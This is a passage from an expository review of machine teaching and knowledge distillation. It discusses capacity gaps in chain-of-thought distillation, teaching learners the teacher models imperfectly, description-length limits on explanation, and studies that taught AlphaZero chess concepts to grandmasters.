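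Li and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the learner's size, but some of their other results suggest that size is not the whole explanation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size. If the general model's gap had been the smallest possible at that size, the specialized model could not have had a smaller one. Teaching other things first therefore seems to remove at least part of the limit, as with exclusive-or. Mixing long and short solutions also helped. The Qwen model with 3 billion parameters averaged 45.9 per cent with one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone.

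Training time also matters. Dang and colleagues measured a solution's difficulty by how unlikely the learner was to produce it, and trained five learners on either the most likely or the least likely solutions from two teachers. After one pass through the data, the likely solutions gave better results almost everywhere. After five passes, they still gave better results on all ten tests for the learner with 3 billion parameters, but the unlikely solutions were better on six tests for the learner with 7 billion and on nine for the one with 8 billion. Size may not explain this difference, because one of the two largest learners specialized in mathematics and the other belonged to a newer generation. Their advantage could come from what they already knew.

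### Measuring the gap again

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeats Li and colleagues' experiments with the Qwen models, but also tests the learners before distillation to see whether either lesson helped. In most cases, distillation made them worse at mathematics, so Li and colleagues had mostly been comparing how much each lesson harmed the learner. The learners had already had extensive training in mathematics, and the new lessons may have disrupted it.

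This also casts doubt on the benefit of mixing. Li and colleagues' mixed training used larger batches, so it updated the learner's parameters a tenth as often as ordinary training. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter learner on the larger teacher's solutions alone, with equally large batches, it did as well as with the mixture, or better. The mixture seems to have helped mainly by changing the learner less.

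For a fairer test, they chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were at least 30 points better than the learners, such as sorting words or keeping track of objects that people swap. They also let each teacher use every problem it had solved. Li and colleagues had kept only the problems both teachers solved, which takes away one of the stronger teacher's advantages. Distillation now helped consistently on 11 tasks in the comparison of teacher sizes and on 10 in the comparison of long and short solutions. The smallest learners did better with the less capable teacher on 8 of those 11 tasks, but they did better with short solutions on only 2 of those 10.

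On a task about the order of events in a person's day, for example, the smallest learner, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored about 25 per cent before distillation. It scored 78 per cent after distillation from a teacher with 14 billion parameters and 62 per cent after distillation from one with 72 billion, so even the less suitable teacher raised its score a great deal. A learner with 3 billion parameters scored 97 per cent with the smaller teacher and 98 per cent with the larger one.

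A much stronger teacher can still be the better choice because it supplies more correct solutions. On a task about closing brackets, the larger teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems and the smaller one solved 49. The average difference between their learners was 18.5 points, but it shrank to 3.25 when both teachers were limited to problems both had solved.

The evidence on individual tasks is weak because most results come from one training run and about 100 test questions. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three runs each and found no reliable sign of a gap. But they had picked tasks where the first run showed no gap or no consistent benefit from distillation, so the eight tasks that did show a gap related to teacher size remain unchecked.

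### Rewriting solutions for the learner

If the difficulty comes partly from how the teacher writes its solutions, rewriting them should help. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, tried this with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which often contain attempts that the model later abandons. These attempts help the model explore a problem but may confuse a learner.

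Luo and colleagues trained a second model to rewrite the solutions. The model earned a higher reward if the learner could easily predict the new reasoning and if that reasoning led the learner to much the same answer as the original. It earned nothing for a rewrite that still contained abandoned steps. They used it only on the 8,819 of 30,000 solutions that had such steps. Unlike Li and colleagues, they also reported the learners' scores before any training.

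| Learner (billions of parameters) | Before training | Original solutions | Partly rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 23.6 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 48.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 |

These are average percentages on six mathematics tests. Rewriting the solutions added about 2.4 points for each learner, and the largest learner's gain averaged 2.6 points over three training runs. Rewriting had a much bigger effect on how much the largest learner forgot. Training on the original solutions reduced its average on two tests of general knowledge and science from 70.0 to 56.3 per cent, while training on the rewritten ones left it at 71.1.

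Some of the improvement in mathematics came from removing abandoned steps. When Luo and colleagues replaced the solutions containing such steps with other DeepSeek-R1 solutions that had none, the largest learner reached 52.7, which accounts for more than a third of the gain. Fitting the rewrites to a particular learner also helped slightly. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 33.9 with solutions rewritten for it, 33.0 with solutions rewritten for the Qwen model and 32.3 with solutions rewritten for the smaller Llama.

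The smallest learner gained as many points as the others but still got only one in seven answers right. It may be close to the limit of what it can learn, or it may lack earlier lessons that the larger models have had. Luo and colleagues changed how the solutions were written without first teaching any missing concepts, so their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

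## When the teacher does not know the learner

Luo and colleagues could fit their solutions to a particular learner because they could run that learner and see how it responded. A teacher often has to guess how the learner will respond. Every smallest teaching set depends on an assumption about the learner. If that assumption is wrong, as with the learner that ranked pebbles by width instead of weight, the lesson can fail even when the learner can represent the right rule.

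Six pebbles, A to F, are ordered from lightest to heaviest. The rule gives the three heaviest label 1 and the rest label 0. The learner places its cut-off at the lowest-ranked pebble it has seen with label 1. If the teacher shows C with label 0 and D with label 1, a learner that ranks pebbles by weight learns the rule exactly.

A second learner ranks the pebbles by width, in the order B, C, A, E, F, D. The rule is a cut-off in this order too, because the three heaviest pebbles are also the three widest. But the only pebble this learner has seen with label 1 is D, the widest, so it wrongly gives label 0 to E and F, two of the four pebbles the teacher left out. With A and E as the lesson, this learner would have learned the rule, but the first learner would have given D label 0.

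Similar mismatches occur in practice. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background of wolf pictures.

### Which mistakes about the learner matter most

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways a teacher can misjudge a learner. The learner in the paper starts with a score for each concept. Whenever an example contradicts a concept, the learner multiplies that concept's score by 1 − η, where η is its learning rate. It then picks a concept at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. If η is 1, it discards contradicted concepts at once, like the learners in the basic theory.

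A wrong estimate of the starting scores does limited harm. Suppose the teacher aims for an expected error of ε, and its estimate of each score is too low by at most a fraction δ₁ or too high by at most a fraction δ₂. Devidze and colleagues proved that the learner's expected error is then at most

ε × (1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁).

If the teacher aims for an error of 0.1 per cent and its estimates are off by up to half in either direction, the actual error is at most 0.3 per cent. There is no guarantee if the teacher overlooks one of the learner's concepts, because δ₁ is then 1.

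However slightly the teacher misjudges the learning rate, η, the learner will be left with an error of at least 50 per cent on some tasks. Suppose the target and its 100 rivals all start with the same score, and a single example contradicts every rival. A teacher who believes that η is 1 shows this example and stops. If η is really 0.5, each rival keeps half its score, and the learner picks the target with a probability of 1/(1 + 50), or about 2 per cent. Raising this above 99 per cent would take 14 such examples in all. A mistake about the learning rate enters the calculation with every example, unlike a mistake about the starting scores, which enters only once.

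Devidze and colleagues also simulated learners that had to tell moths from butterflies in 160 pictures. A teacher who overestimated the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, mainly by stopping too early. They suggest that the teacher should measure the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop.

They proved a guarantee for mismatched features, but it holds only if the mismatch is small and small shifts in the items change few labels. The limit on the error also loosens quickly as the mismatch grows. With η at 0.5, a mismatch that could change the labels of three examples in the lesson makes the limit eight times as high. The theorem is therefore useful when the teacher and learner use nearly the same features, but not when one ranks by weight and the other by width.

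### Accurate teachers and aligned teachers

*Representational alignment* is how closely two parties agree on which items are similar. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task called GRADE, designed to vary this alignment independently of how much the teacher knows.

The items in GRADE fill a square grid, with similar items close together. Each class of items is a quadrant of the grid in one version and a column in another. The teacher sees a label for every item and reveals one item per class, chosen using the centre of the class on the teacher's grid. The learner sees the same items on its own grid and has to label the rest. To reduce alignment, the researchers swapped pairs of items so that the two grids no longer matched. To increase the teacher's error rate, they replaced some of its labels with wrong ones.

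The first experiments used simulated learners that copy the label of the nearest revealed item. They tested these learners on a six-by-six grid, with teacher error rates from 0 to 90 per cent and many levels of swapping. Unless the error rate was too high, better alignment led to better results at a given error rate. Some learners did better with an error-prone teacher whose grid resembled theirs than with a more accurate teacher whose grid did not. This happens because an item at the centre of its class on the teacher's grid may lie among items of another class on the learner's, so the learner copies a correct label to the wrong neighbours.

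The researchers then recruited 480 people as learners, in 24 groups of 20, one for each combination of two kinds of item, two class layouts and six levels of alignment. Some people saw a grid of blank cells, where only position mattered. Others saw 49 stick-figure dinosaurs, arranged by features such as body length and neck angle. Learners generally labelled more items correctly when the teacher was better aligned with them. This pattern was less clear when the classes were columns, where the correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs but only 0.59 for the blank cells. With six levels of alignment, a correlation of 0.59 could easily be chance. Several participants ignored how close the cells were to each other and labelled the grid in tile patterns. Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people do not expect classes to form columns.

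Their most striking comparison is that a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 led to about the same accuracy as one with 40 per cent errors and an alignment of 0.8. However, every teacher in the human experiment was error-free, and the researchers simulated errors afterwards by randomly changing answers in the scoring key. Someone who had labelled 90 per cent of a four-class grid correctly would then score about 55 per cent at an error rate of 40 per cent. The researchers therefore measured the effect of alignment on people but only calculated the effect of teacher error. People who saw real errors might have noticed them and stopped trusting the teacher.

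### One lesson for many learners

A teacher who knows how a learner sees the items can choose examples to suit that learner, but suiting a whole class is harder. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated a teacher who knew every learner's grid, tried 100 random lessons and kept the one with the best average result. Accuracy was high with one learner, fell rapidly as the class grew and then levelled off.

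Part of this drop is probably because the teacher may reveal only one item per class. In the pebble example, showing both D and E with label 1 would teach both learners, but a teacher limited to one pebble per label can teach only one of them. A longer lesson can make up for some of the differences between learners.

The researchers also assigned 1,000 simulated learners to 30 teachers. When they used both error rate and alignment to choose a teacher for each learner, average accuracy was 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random assignment. But assigning every learner to the most accurate teacher also gave 39 per cent, and the best possible assignment gave 49 per cent. Considering alignment mainly helped the top tenth of learners, who reached 61 per cent instead of 57. In a second pool, where learners came in clusters with similar grids, considering alignment raised the average from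 37 to 38 per cent.

Sucholutsky and colleagues acknowledge that copying the nearest example is a very crude model of a person. Their simulated learners also never change how they see the items, and they get a single lesson with no sign of whether the teacher is reliable.

### Asking the learner

In the pebble example, one question is enough to correct the teacher's mistake. After showing C and D, the teacher asks about E. The learner that ranks by weight answers 1, but the learner that ranks by width answers 0. The teacher then gives the second learner E with label 1, which moves its cut-off to the correct place.

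A teacher who does not know the learner and cannot question it may need a very long lesson. If the learner's only wrong candidate differs from the target on one item out of 1,000, a teacher who does not know which item may have to show all 1,000, as with the machine parts. But if the learner first labels every item, the teacher can see whether it has made a mistake and where.

A learner whose concepts and methods are unknown to the teacher is called a *black box*. One way to teach it is to let it label everything, correct one mistake and repeat, but this can be slow. If the true cut-off is 618 and the learner starts at 1, the teacher might correct item 1, after which the learner moves its cut-off to 2, and so on for 617 rounds. Correcting item 617 at the start would have been enough, but the teacher does not know that the learner uses a cut-off.

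Dasgupta, Hsu, Poulis and Zhu proposed a faster method in 2019, which Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, refined. As Filho, Laber and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Time-Constrained Learning*, the teacher keeps a weight for each item. In each round:

- The learner labels every item.
- The teacher doubles the weights of the items it got wrong, and repeats this until those weights add up to more than 1.
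- The teacher shows a random sample of items, in which heavier items are more likely to appear. The sample size is on the order of log *n*, where *n* is an estimate of the number of concepts in the learner's class.

In the row of 1,000 items, the learner gets item 617 wrong every time its cut-off is too low, so the item's weight grows until the item is very likely to appear in the sample.

A counting argument limits how long this can take. Let *t* be the size of the smallest teaching set for this learner, which the teacher does not know, and let each of the *m* items start with a weight of 1/*m*. Every wrong concept mislabels at least one of those *t* items, so every doubling applies to at least one of them. No weight can reach 2, because the teacher stops doubling once the total passes 1. Each of the *t* items can therefore double at most log₂(2*m*) times, which limits the number of doublings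 to *t* × log₂(2*m*). With suitable sampling, the examples so far very probably rule out every concept whose mistakes already weigh more than 1, so each new round needs at least one more doubling. The total number of examples is then on the order of

*t* × log *m* × log *n*.

For the cut-offs, this means at most 20 doublings and on the order of 200 examples. An informed teacher needs only a hundredth as many, but this teacher does not have to know what kind of rule the learner is considering.

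The argument assumes that the learner's class contains the target and that the learner may pick the least helpful concept that fits the examples. Cicalese and colleagues also studied learners whose class lacks the target, where the teacher aims for the best available approximation. They proved better limits for learners that change their answer gradually or choose at random among the concepts that fit. Liu (2017), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, analysed another teacher that questions its learner, and gave limits on the number of both questions and examples.

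Answering the questions can take more effort than studying the examples. Twenty rounds on a row of 1,000 items would require 20,000 answers, which is easy for a program but unreasonable for a person. Even when the learner was a program, Filho and colleagues found that the weighting method did worse than random examples under a time limit, although it needs fewer examples to reach a given accuracy. The method adds only a few examples per round, and the learner spends much of the time labelling items and retraining.

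The paper's own method doubles the number of examples in each round. A fifth of the new examples are ones the learner got wrong, and the rest are random. In 68 combinations of learning program and dataset, the method clearly beat random examples 33 times and clearly lost 9 times. When mistakes made up nine tenths of the new examples, it won 19 times and lost 38. Teaching a learner mostly from its mistakes gives it a distorted picture of the ordinary cases.

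### Language models as teachers

A teacher can also try to predict the learner's answers instead of asking for them. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested this in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* with two models from the Flan-T5 family. The smaller one answered 58 per cent of a set of reasoning questions correctly on its own. The larger one was allowed to explain only some of the questions, so it had to choose where an explanation would help most. It used a few of the learner's past answers to predict how confident the learner would be in the correct answer with and without an explanation, then explained the questions with the largest difference.

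Explaining a fifth of the questions in this way raised the learner's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. When the learner reported its own confidence, the same number of explanations raised accuracy to 76 per cent, so asking the learner worked considerably better than having the teacher predict. The teacher also needed the correct answers to make its predictions. When it had to rely on its own answers, the gain fell to 2 points. Adapting the explanations to the learner had a smaller effect, and with a larger pair of models the 2.4-point gain was not statistically significant.

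Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, examined how 12 newer models decide what to teach. In their task, a learner moves down a network of points and collects rewards, but it knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, and can reveal one connection. In one example, the learner earns a total of 4 and finishes at a point worth 1, although another connection would have taken it to a final point worth 3. The learner always takes the best path it knows, so it must be unaware of that connection. Revealing it raises the total to 6. A teacher who ignored the learner might reveal the connection with the largest rewards at its two ends, which is the right answer in some networks and a poor one in others.

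The researchers compared each model's choices with those of several idealised teachers. Most models came closest to the teacher who works out from the learner's path which connections the learner is missing. People who did the same task were more divided, and many seemed to follow the simple reward rule.

Telling the models to think about the learner did not reliably help. In one condition, they first had to mark three connections that the learner probably did not know. They did this well, but their teaching on later networks did not consistently improve. The same exercise had helped people. Marking the connections with the largest rewards made several models worse at teaching.

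Harootonian and colleagues caution that a close match does not prove that a model represents what the learner knows, because a learned shortcut could produce the same choices. The task also removes much of the difficulty of teaching an unfamiliar learner. The models were given instructions on how the learner chooses its path, and model and learner saw the same points and rewards. The models had to infer which facts the learner was missing, but not whether it saw the items differently, as the learner that ranked pebbles by width did.

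## Explaining in words or code instead of examples

The instruction "Give label 1 to the three heaviest" would have corrected the learner that ranked pebbles by width, but only if that learner knew the word "heavy" and could compare weights. Descriptions, like examples, rely on what the teacher and the learner already share.

### Description length

The *description length* of a concept, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that labels every item correctly. This length depends on the programming language, but by the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the concept, because a program in the old language will run in the new one once someone adds an interpreter. An interpreter of a few thousand bits adds little to a million-bit description but is far longer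 than a 50-bit description, so the length of a short description means little unless we specify who will read it.

Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Conditional Teaching Size*, measure description length relative to a library of concepts that the reader already has. A program can use any of these concepts with a single call. In a language with eight instructions, choosing an instruction takes 3 bits. Choosing among 16 library concepts takes another 4, so a call takes 7 bits. If one of those concepts would otherwise take 40 instructions, or 120 bits, a description that uses it is up to 113 bits shorter for a reader who already knows it. Kim's definition of *jeong* is also short because it relies on what Korean readers already know.

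A larger vocabulary never makes the shortest description of a concept longer, because the writer can ignore the new words, but it can make a lesson by example longer. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits, and takes 3, 5 and 7 to mean the odd numbers. If it then learns a word for prime numbers, "prime" may become the shortest rule that fits, and a teacher who means "odd" will have to add 9 to the lesson. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo call this *interposition* and prove that, for almost every concept, some piece of prior knowledge has this effect.

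### Exact and approximate explanations

Suppose a rule gives label 0 to all but 10 arbitrary items in the row of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten exceptions, so it takes about 78 bits to specify them. A cleverer code would not help much, because there are so few short programs that at most about one in 900 of these rules can have a description shorter than 68 bits. Examples do no better. A teacher could show the ten exceptions to a learner who knows there are exactly ten, but this conveys the same 78 bits.

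An approximate explanation can be far shorter than an exact one. "Always 0" takes only a few bits and is right 99 per cent of the time. Adding five of the exceptions takes about 43 bits and raises the accuracy to 99.5 per cent. Whether an approximation is good enough depends on what the exceptions are. If they are the faulty parts in a machine, "always 0" doesn't help an inspector find any of them.

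### A claimed limit on explaining AI

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses description length to derive limits on how well people can understand AI systems. Rao treats a system as a function from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a second function that approximates the first. An explanation counts as understandable if its description length is below some threshold.

Some of Rao's results follow directly from these definitions. A perfect explanation must be as long as the system's own description length, and any clearly shorter explanation must be wrong on at least one input. Otherwise, it would be a shorter description of the same system. Rao also derives a lower limit on the error, but only for the worst single input. With labels of 0 and 1, one mistake pushes that error to its maximum, so "always 0" does as badly on the row of 1,000 items as a rule that gets all of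 them wrong.

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The argument depends on the error of the best short explanation growing as systems become more complex. Rao asserts this but does not derive it, and it is not true in general. With a million items and 10,000 arbitrary exceptions, an exact description takes about 81,000 bits, roughly a thousand times as many as before, but the rule "always 0" is still right 99 per cent of the time. The conclusion holds if "negligible error" means no error on any input. Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands of complex systems, but the act requires "sufficient transparency", which need not mean an explanation without errors.

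Concepts with no pattern are hard to explain, but Rao overstates how hard. Suppose coin flips decide the labels of 1,024 items. Rao's theorem implies that any explanation shorter than about 1,000 bits will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of them. But a description can list the first 768 labels and use one more bit to give the more common label among the other 256. This takes about 769 bits and gets at most 128 items wrong, or 12.5 per cent. The proof fails because it undercounts the explanations of that length, and so underestimates the chance that one of them fits well. The same calculation works for explanations of up to about 170 bits, so a random labelling almost certainly has no explanation that short with an accuracy above 75 per cent.

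Another of Rao's theorems gives a minimum error for short explanations of any function whose output changes no faster than a certain rate. A constant function meets that condition, but a very short program can describe it with no error. So the theorem could hold only for the hardest functions of this kind.

Description length is also an imperfect measure of what people can understand, because it ignores how long the program takes to run. In Go, the rules plus the instruction "play a move that forces a win, if there is one" exactly describe winning play. A program that follows this instruction by searching every possible continuation is short, but no person or computer could finish the search. A useful explanation of move 37 would have to be both short enough to read and quick enough to apply.

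### Chaitin's theorem

Even when a concept has no short explanation, it may be impossible to prove that none exists. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that this limit applies to any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. For each such set, there is a number *L* such that the axioms can never prove, for any particular concept, that its description length is more than *L* bits.

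To see why, imagine a program that goes through every possible proof in turn. It stops when it finds a proof that some concept has a description length above 20,000 bits, and then produces that concept's labels. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, including the axioms and the rules of proof. If it found such a proof, the program would itself be a 10,000-bit description of the concept, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove that a description length is above a limit when it isn't, so the search never succeeds. Replacing 20,000 with a larger number adds only a few bits to the program, so the argument also works for higher limits.

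Almost all large concepts are above the limit. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible labellings of a million items have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of labels. Nearly every labelling therefore needs almost a million bits, but the axioms in the example cannot prove this for any particular one. Stronger axioms raise the limit, but only by roughly the number of bits needed to state them.

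Producing a short explanation proves that one exists, but there is no general way to prove that a given complex concept lacks one. The same is true of approximate explanations, because proving that a concept has no short approximate explanation would also prove that it has no short exact one. If people fail to put the concept behind move 37 into words, there may be no short explanation or they may not have found it, and they may have no way to prove which.

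### Languages that allow such proofs

Proofs of this kind are possible in languages too limited to express the program in Chaitin's argument. A decision tree, for example, checks one yes-or-no feature at a time and gives a label at the end of each branch. Suppose it has to tell whether an odd number of ten switches are up. Every branch must check all ten switches, because any switch it skipped could change the answer, so the tree needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches. This doesn't rule out a short explanation in another language, since one that includes exclusive-or needs only nine steps.

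A time limit also makes it possible to prove that a program is the shortest one for a task. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, point out that no algorithm can always find the shortest program, because some programs run forever and no general method can recognise them. If every program has to finish within a fixed number of steps, a computer can try them all in order of length, and the first one that works is the shortest within that limit, though a shorter program that needs more time might still exist.

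### Examples measured in bits

Telle and colleagues used time-limited programs to measure examples and descriptions in the same unit. Their learner picks the shortest program that fits the examples. The *teaching size* of a concept is the number of bits in the smallest set of examples that leads this learner to a correct program. Unlike the teaching dimension, which only counts examples, the teaching size accounts for their length. The researchers proved that, with a suitable time limit, this learner can learn any function that some program computes within that limit. Their scheme also passes Goldman and Mathias's test for private codes.

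One of their concepts is the left shift, which moves the first character of a string of 0s and 1s to the end. In a language with seven instructions, the program for it is 11 instructions long. One example is never enough to teach it, because one of two shorter programs will always fit that example. Both remove the first character, but one always adds a 0 at the end and the other always adds a 1. The teacher can rule out both with one string that starts with 0 and one that starts with 1, such as 0100, which becomes 1000, and 10010, which becomes 00101.

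The researchers tried every set of examples with up to seven characters in total and found lessons for 5,062 programs. About half of these lessons had two examples, and none had more than four. In another run, they encoded the examples more compactly and went up to 15 bits. The examples almost always took fewer bits than the program, which the researchers see as a justification for teaching by example.

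The choice of concepts favours this result. The selection went through lessons from the shortest up and stopped at 15 bits, so it could not include a short program that needed a long lesson. In the same code, the two examples of the left shift take 38 bits, while its program takes 31.

There is also a limit to how much shorter examples can be than a description. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo proved that a concept's description length is at most its teaching size plus a constant. The constant is essentially the length of the learner's program, because that program and the examples together describe the concept. This leaves plenty of room for savings when concepts are tiny. But if a concept takes a million bits to describe and the learner's program is short, the examples must also total almost a million bits.

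Learning from examples also takes more work. A learner given the left-shift program can run it, while a learner given examples has to rule out all of the roughly 330 million shorter sequences of instructions. Each additional instruction in the program multiplies that number by about seven.

### One instruction or 100 examples

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) measured how many examples an instruction can replace when training a language model. The instructions were short Python programs, each of which computed a randomly generated arithmetic function. The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the code of 100 functions and 30 worked examples of each. They then trained it on the code of 100 new functions without any examples, and tested whether it could work out the results of those functions without seeing their code. For comparison,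 they gave a model the same first stage but then trained it on examples of a new function instead of its code. Training on one function's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples.

The standard of comparison was not very high, since the model trained on code got only 37 per cent of the answers right on average. It was more reliable when the code was in the prompt. The first stage was also essential, because without it the model learned little or nothing from the code of the new functions. That stage used 3,000 worked examples, so even if each instruction saves 100 examples, the method needs about 30 new functions to save as many examples as the first stage used.

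Code worked better than an equivalent description in English, although the difference was smaller for larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest that English may be too ambiguous or wordy, or that the models' earlier training has made them better at reasoning from code. Either way, the result depends on the learner already being able to read Python.

Cook and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. After training on examples in which some shifts were much more common than others, the model's accuracy varied with the size of the shift. Training on the ciphers' code made it more consistent, and training on both the code and the uneven examples gave the best results. The researchers think the code corrected the bias in the examples, while the examples helped the model carry out the instructions in the code.

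### Naming the feature that matters

A teacher can also add a few words to each correction. In *discriminative feature feedback*, the learner labels a new item and justifies its answer by pointing to an earlier item with that label. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that distinguishes the two items. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the example of a learner that mistakes a horse for a zebra and points to an earlier picture of a zebra. The teacher answers that the new animal is a horse because it has no stripes.

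They proved that feature feedback can reduce the number of mistakes from infinitely many to one. Suppose every item has an endless list of yes-or-no features, and the concept is one of them. If the learner receives only labels, a badly chosen sequence of items can make it wrong every time, because infinitely many features always remain possible. With feature feedback, it makes at most one mistake, because it can answer 0 until it is wrong, and the teacher then names the feature that decides the label.

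The advantage is smaller when the list of features is finite. If there are 1,024 features, a learner that receives only labels can always give the answer that most of the remaining features support. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so the learner makes at most ten. Naming one of the 1,024 features conveys ten bits, as much as ten labels can. The teacher in this example also states the whole rule at once, but a single correction can't do that if the rule has several parts. Bar Oz and colleagues studied rules with *R* groups of items, each defined by up to *M* required features, and one default label for everything else. The learner can keep its mistakes to *R* × *M*, however many other features there are.

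A teacher's errors can do much more harm with this kind of feedback than with labels alone. Suppose a learner would make at most 10 mistakes with a perfect teacher, but its teacher gives wrong feedback in 10 rounds. If the learner starts over after every eleventh mistake, it will make at most 120 mistakes in total. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that in some tasks no strategy can guarantee fewer than 98. With labels alone, once the teacher has made many errors, each further error adds little more than one mistake.

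The tasks behind this result are contrived. The teacher's explanations work like parts of a coded message, so a learner with nine of them knows nothing about the rule, but adding the tenth gives it the whole rule. More natural tasks can be less sensitive to errors. If the items fall into *m* groups, and for any two groups with different labels some single feature separates them, a learner may make on the order of *m*² mistakes with a perfect teacher, but each teacher error adds only on the order of *m* more.

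## Teaching people and testing what they learned

Teaching a concept by example does not require putting it into words. Schut and colleagues relied on this when they tried to teach four current or former world chess champions concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Their study appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023 and in the journal PNAS in 2025.

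### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations with the help of a neural network. For each position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept, such as how active the pieces are, often explains this choice. To find the concept, they looked for a list of weights, one for each value in a layer of the network, that scores each position in the chosen line higher than the position at the same depth in a rejected line. Of all the lists that do this, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. They call this list a concept vector.

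Suppose a layer has only three values. After two moves, they are 2, 1 and 5 in the chosen line and 2, 4 and 1 in the rejected one. A weight of 1 on the third value gives scores of 5 and 1, which separates the lines correctly, but so would a weight of −1 on the second value. Many sets of weights can separate a single pair of lines, so the researchers also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off after one move, after two moves, and so on.

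The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, using positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. To choose which layers of the network to search, they ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through it and counted the independent directions in which each layer's activity varied. Layer 19 had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. Layer 23, which helps to choose the move, had 6,771 and 6,544 respectively. Two other late layers showed little or no difference, so the researchers concentrated on layers 19 and 23.

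### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors could be useless or already familiar to people. The first filter tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was a version of AlphaZero's network saved partway through training. For each concept, the researchers collected *prototypes*, positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line again scores higher on the vector than a rejected one. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then counted how often it picked AlphaZero's move on the others. For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

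The students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations. However, students trained on prototypes also improved more in random positions than students trained on random positions did, so part of the gain was general chess skill rather than knowledge of the concept.

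This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to how they chose the student, which was the latest version that agreed with AlphaZero on fewer than a fifth of the concept's test positions. Most candidates probably had no suitable version that still lacked the concept. The figure does not show how many concepts students tried and failed to learn, and the paper does not report that number.

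The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers reconstructed each concept vector from the main directions in which the network's activity varies during human games, then from those for AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and activity during human games varies only in the first direction. The best reconstruction is then (3, 0), which has a squared error of 16. If activity during AlphaZero's games varies in both directions, the second reconstruction has no error, and the novelty score is 16 − 0 = 16. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error regardless of how many directions were used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

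About 24 of every 1,000 candidates passed the first filter, and 17 or 18 passed both. The study can therefore show that people can learn some machine concepts, but not that they can learn most of them. It also does not show that the other 98 per cent are unteachable, because the filters rejected them for other reasons. The search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction in a layer.

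Neither filter involved a person. An earlier version of AlphaZero has the same architecture as its teacher and probably represents positions in a similar way, so what it can learn is weak evidence of what a grandmaster can learn. The novelty score is also indirect, since a player might understand a plan that rarely appears in human games, perhaps because opponents seldom allow it.

### Four grandmasters

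In the first of three phases, the grandmasters tried to solve a set of puzzles, which gave a baseline. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random and never told the players which ones shared a concept. Three players worked on three concepts each and the fourth on four, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The paper's count of 36 to 48 puzzles per player includes the repeats in the second phase. Three of the players saw 24 different puzzles, and the fourth saw about 32.

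| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to make a threat elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

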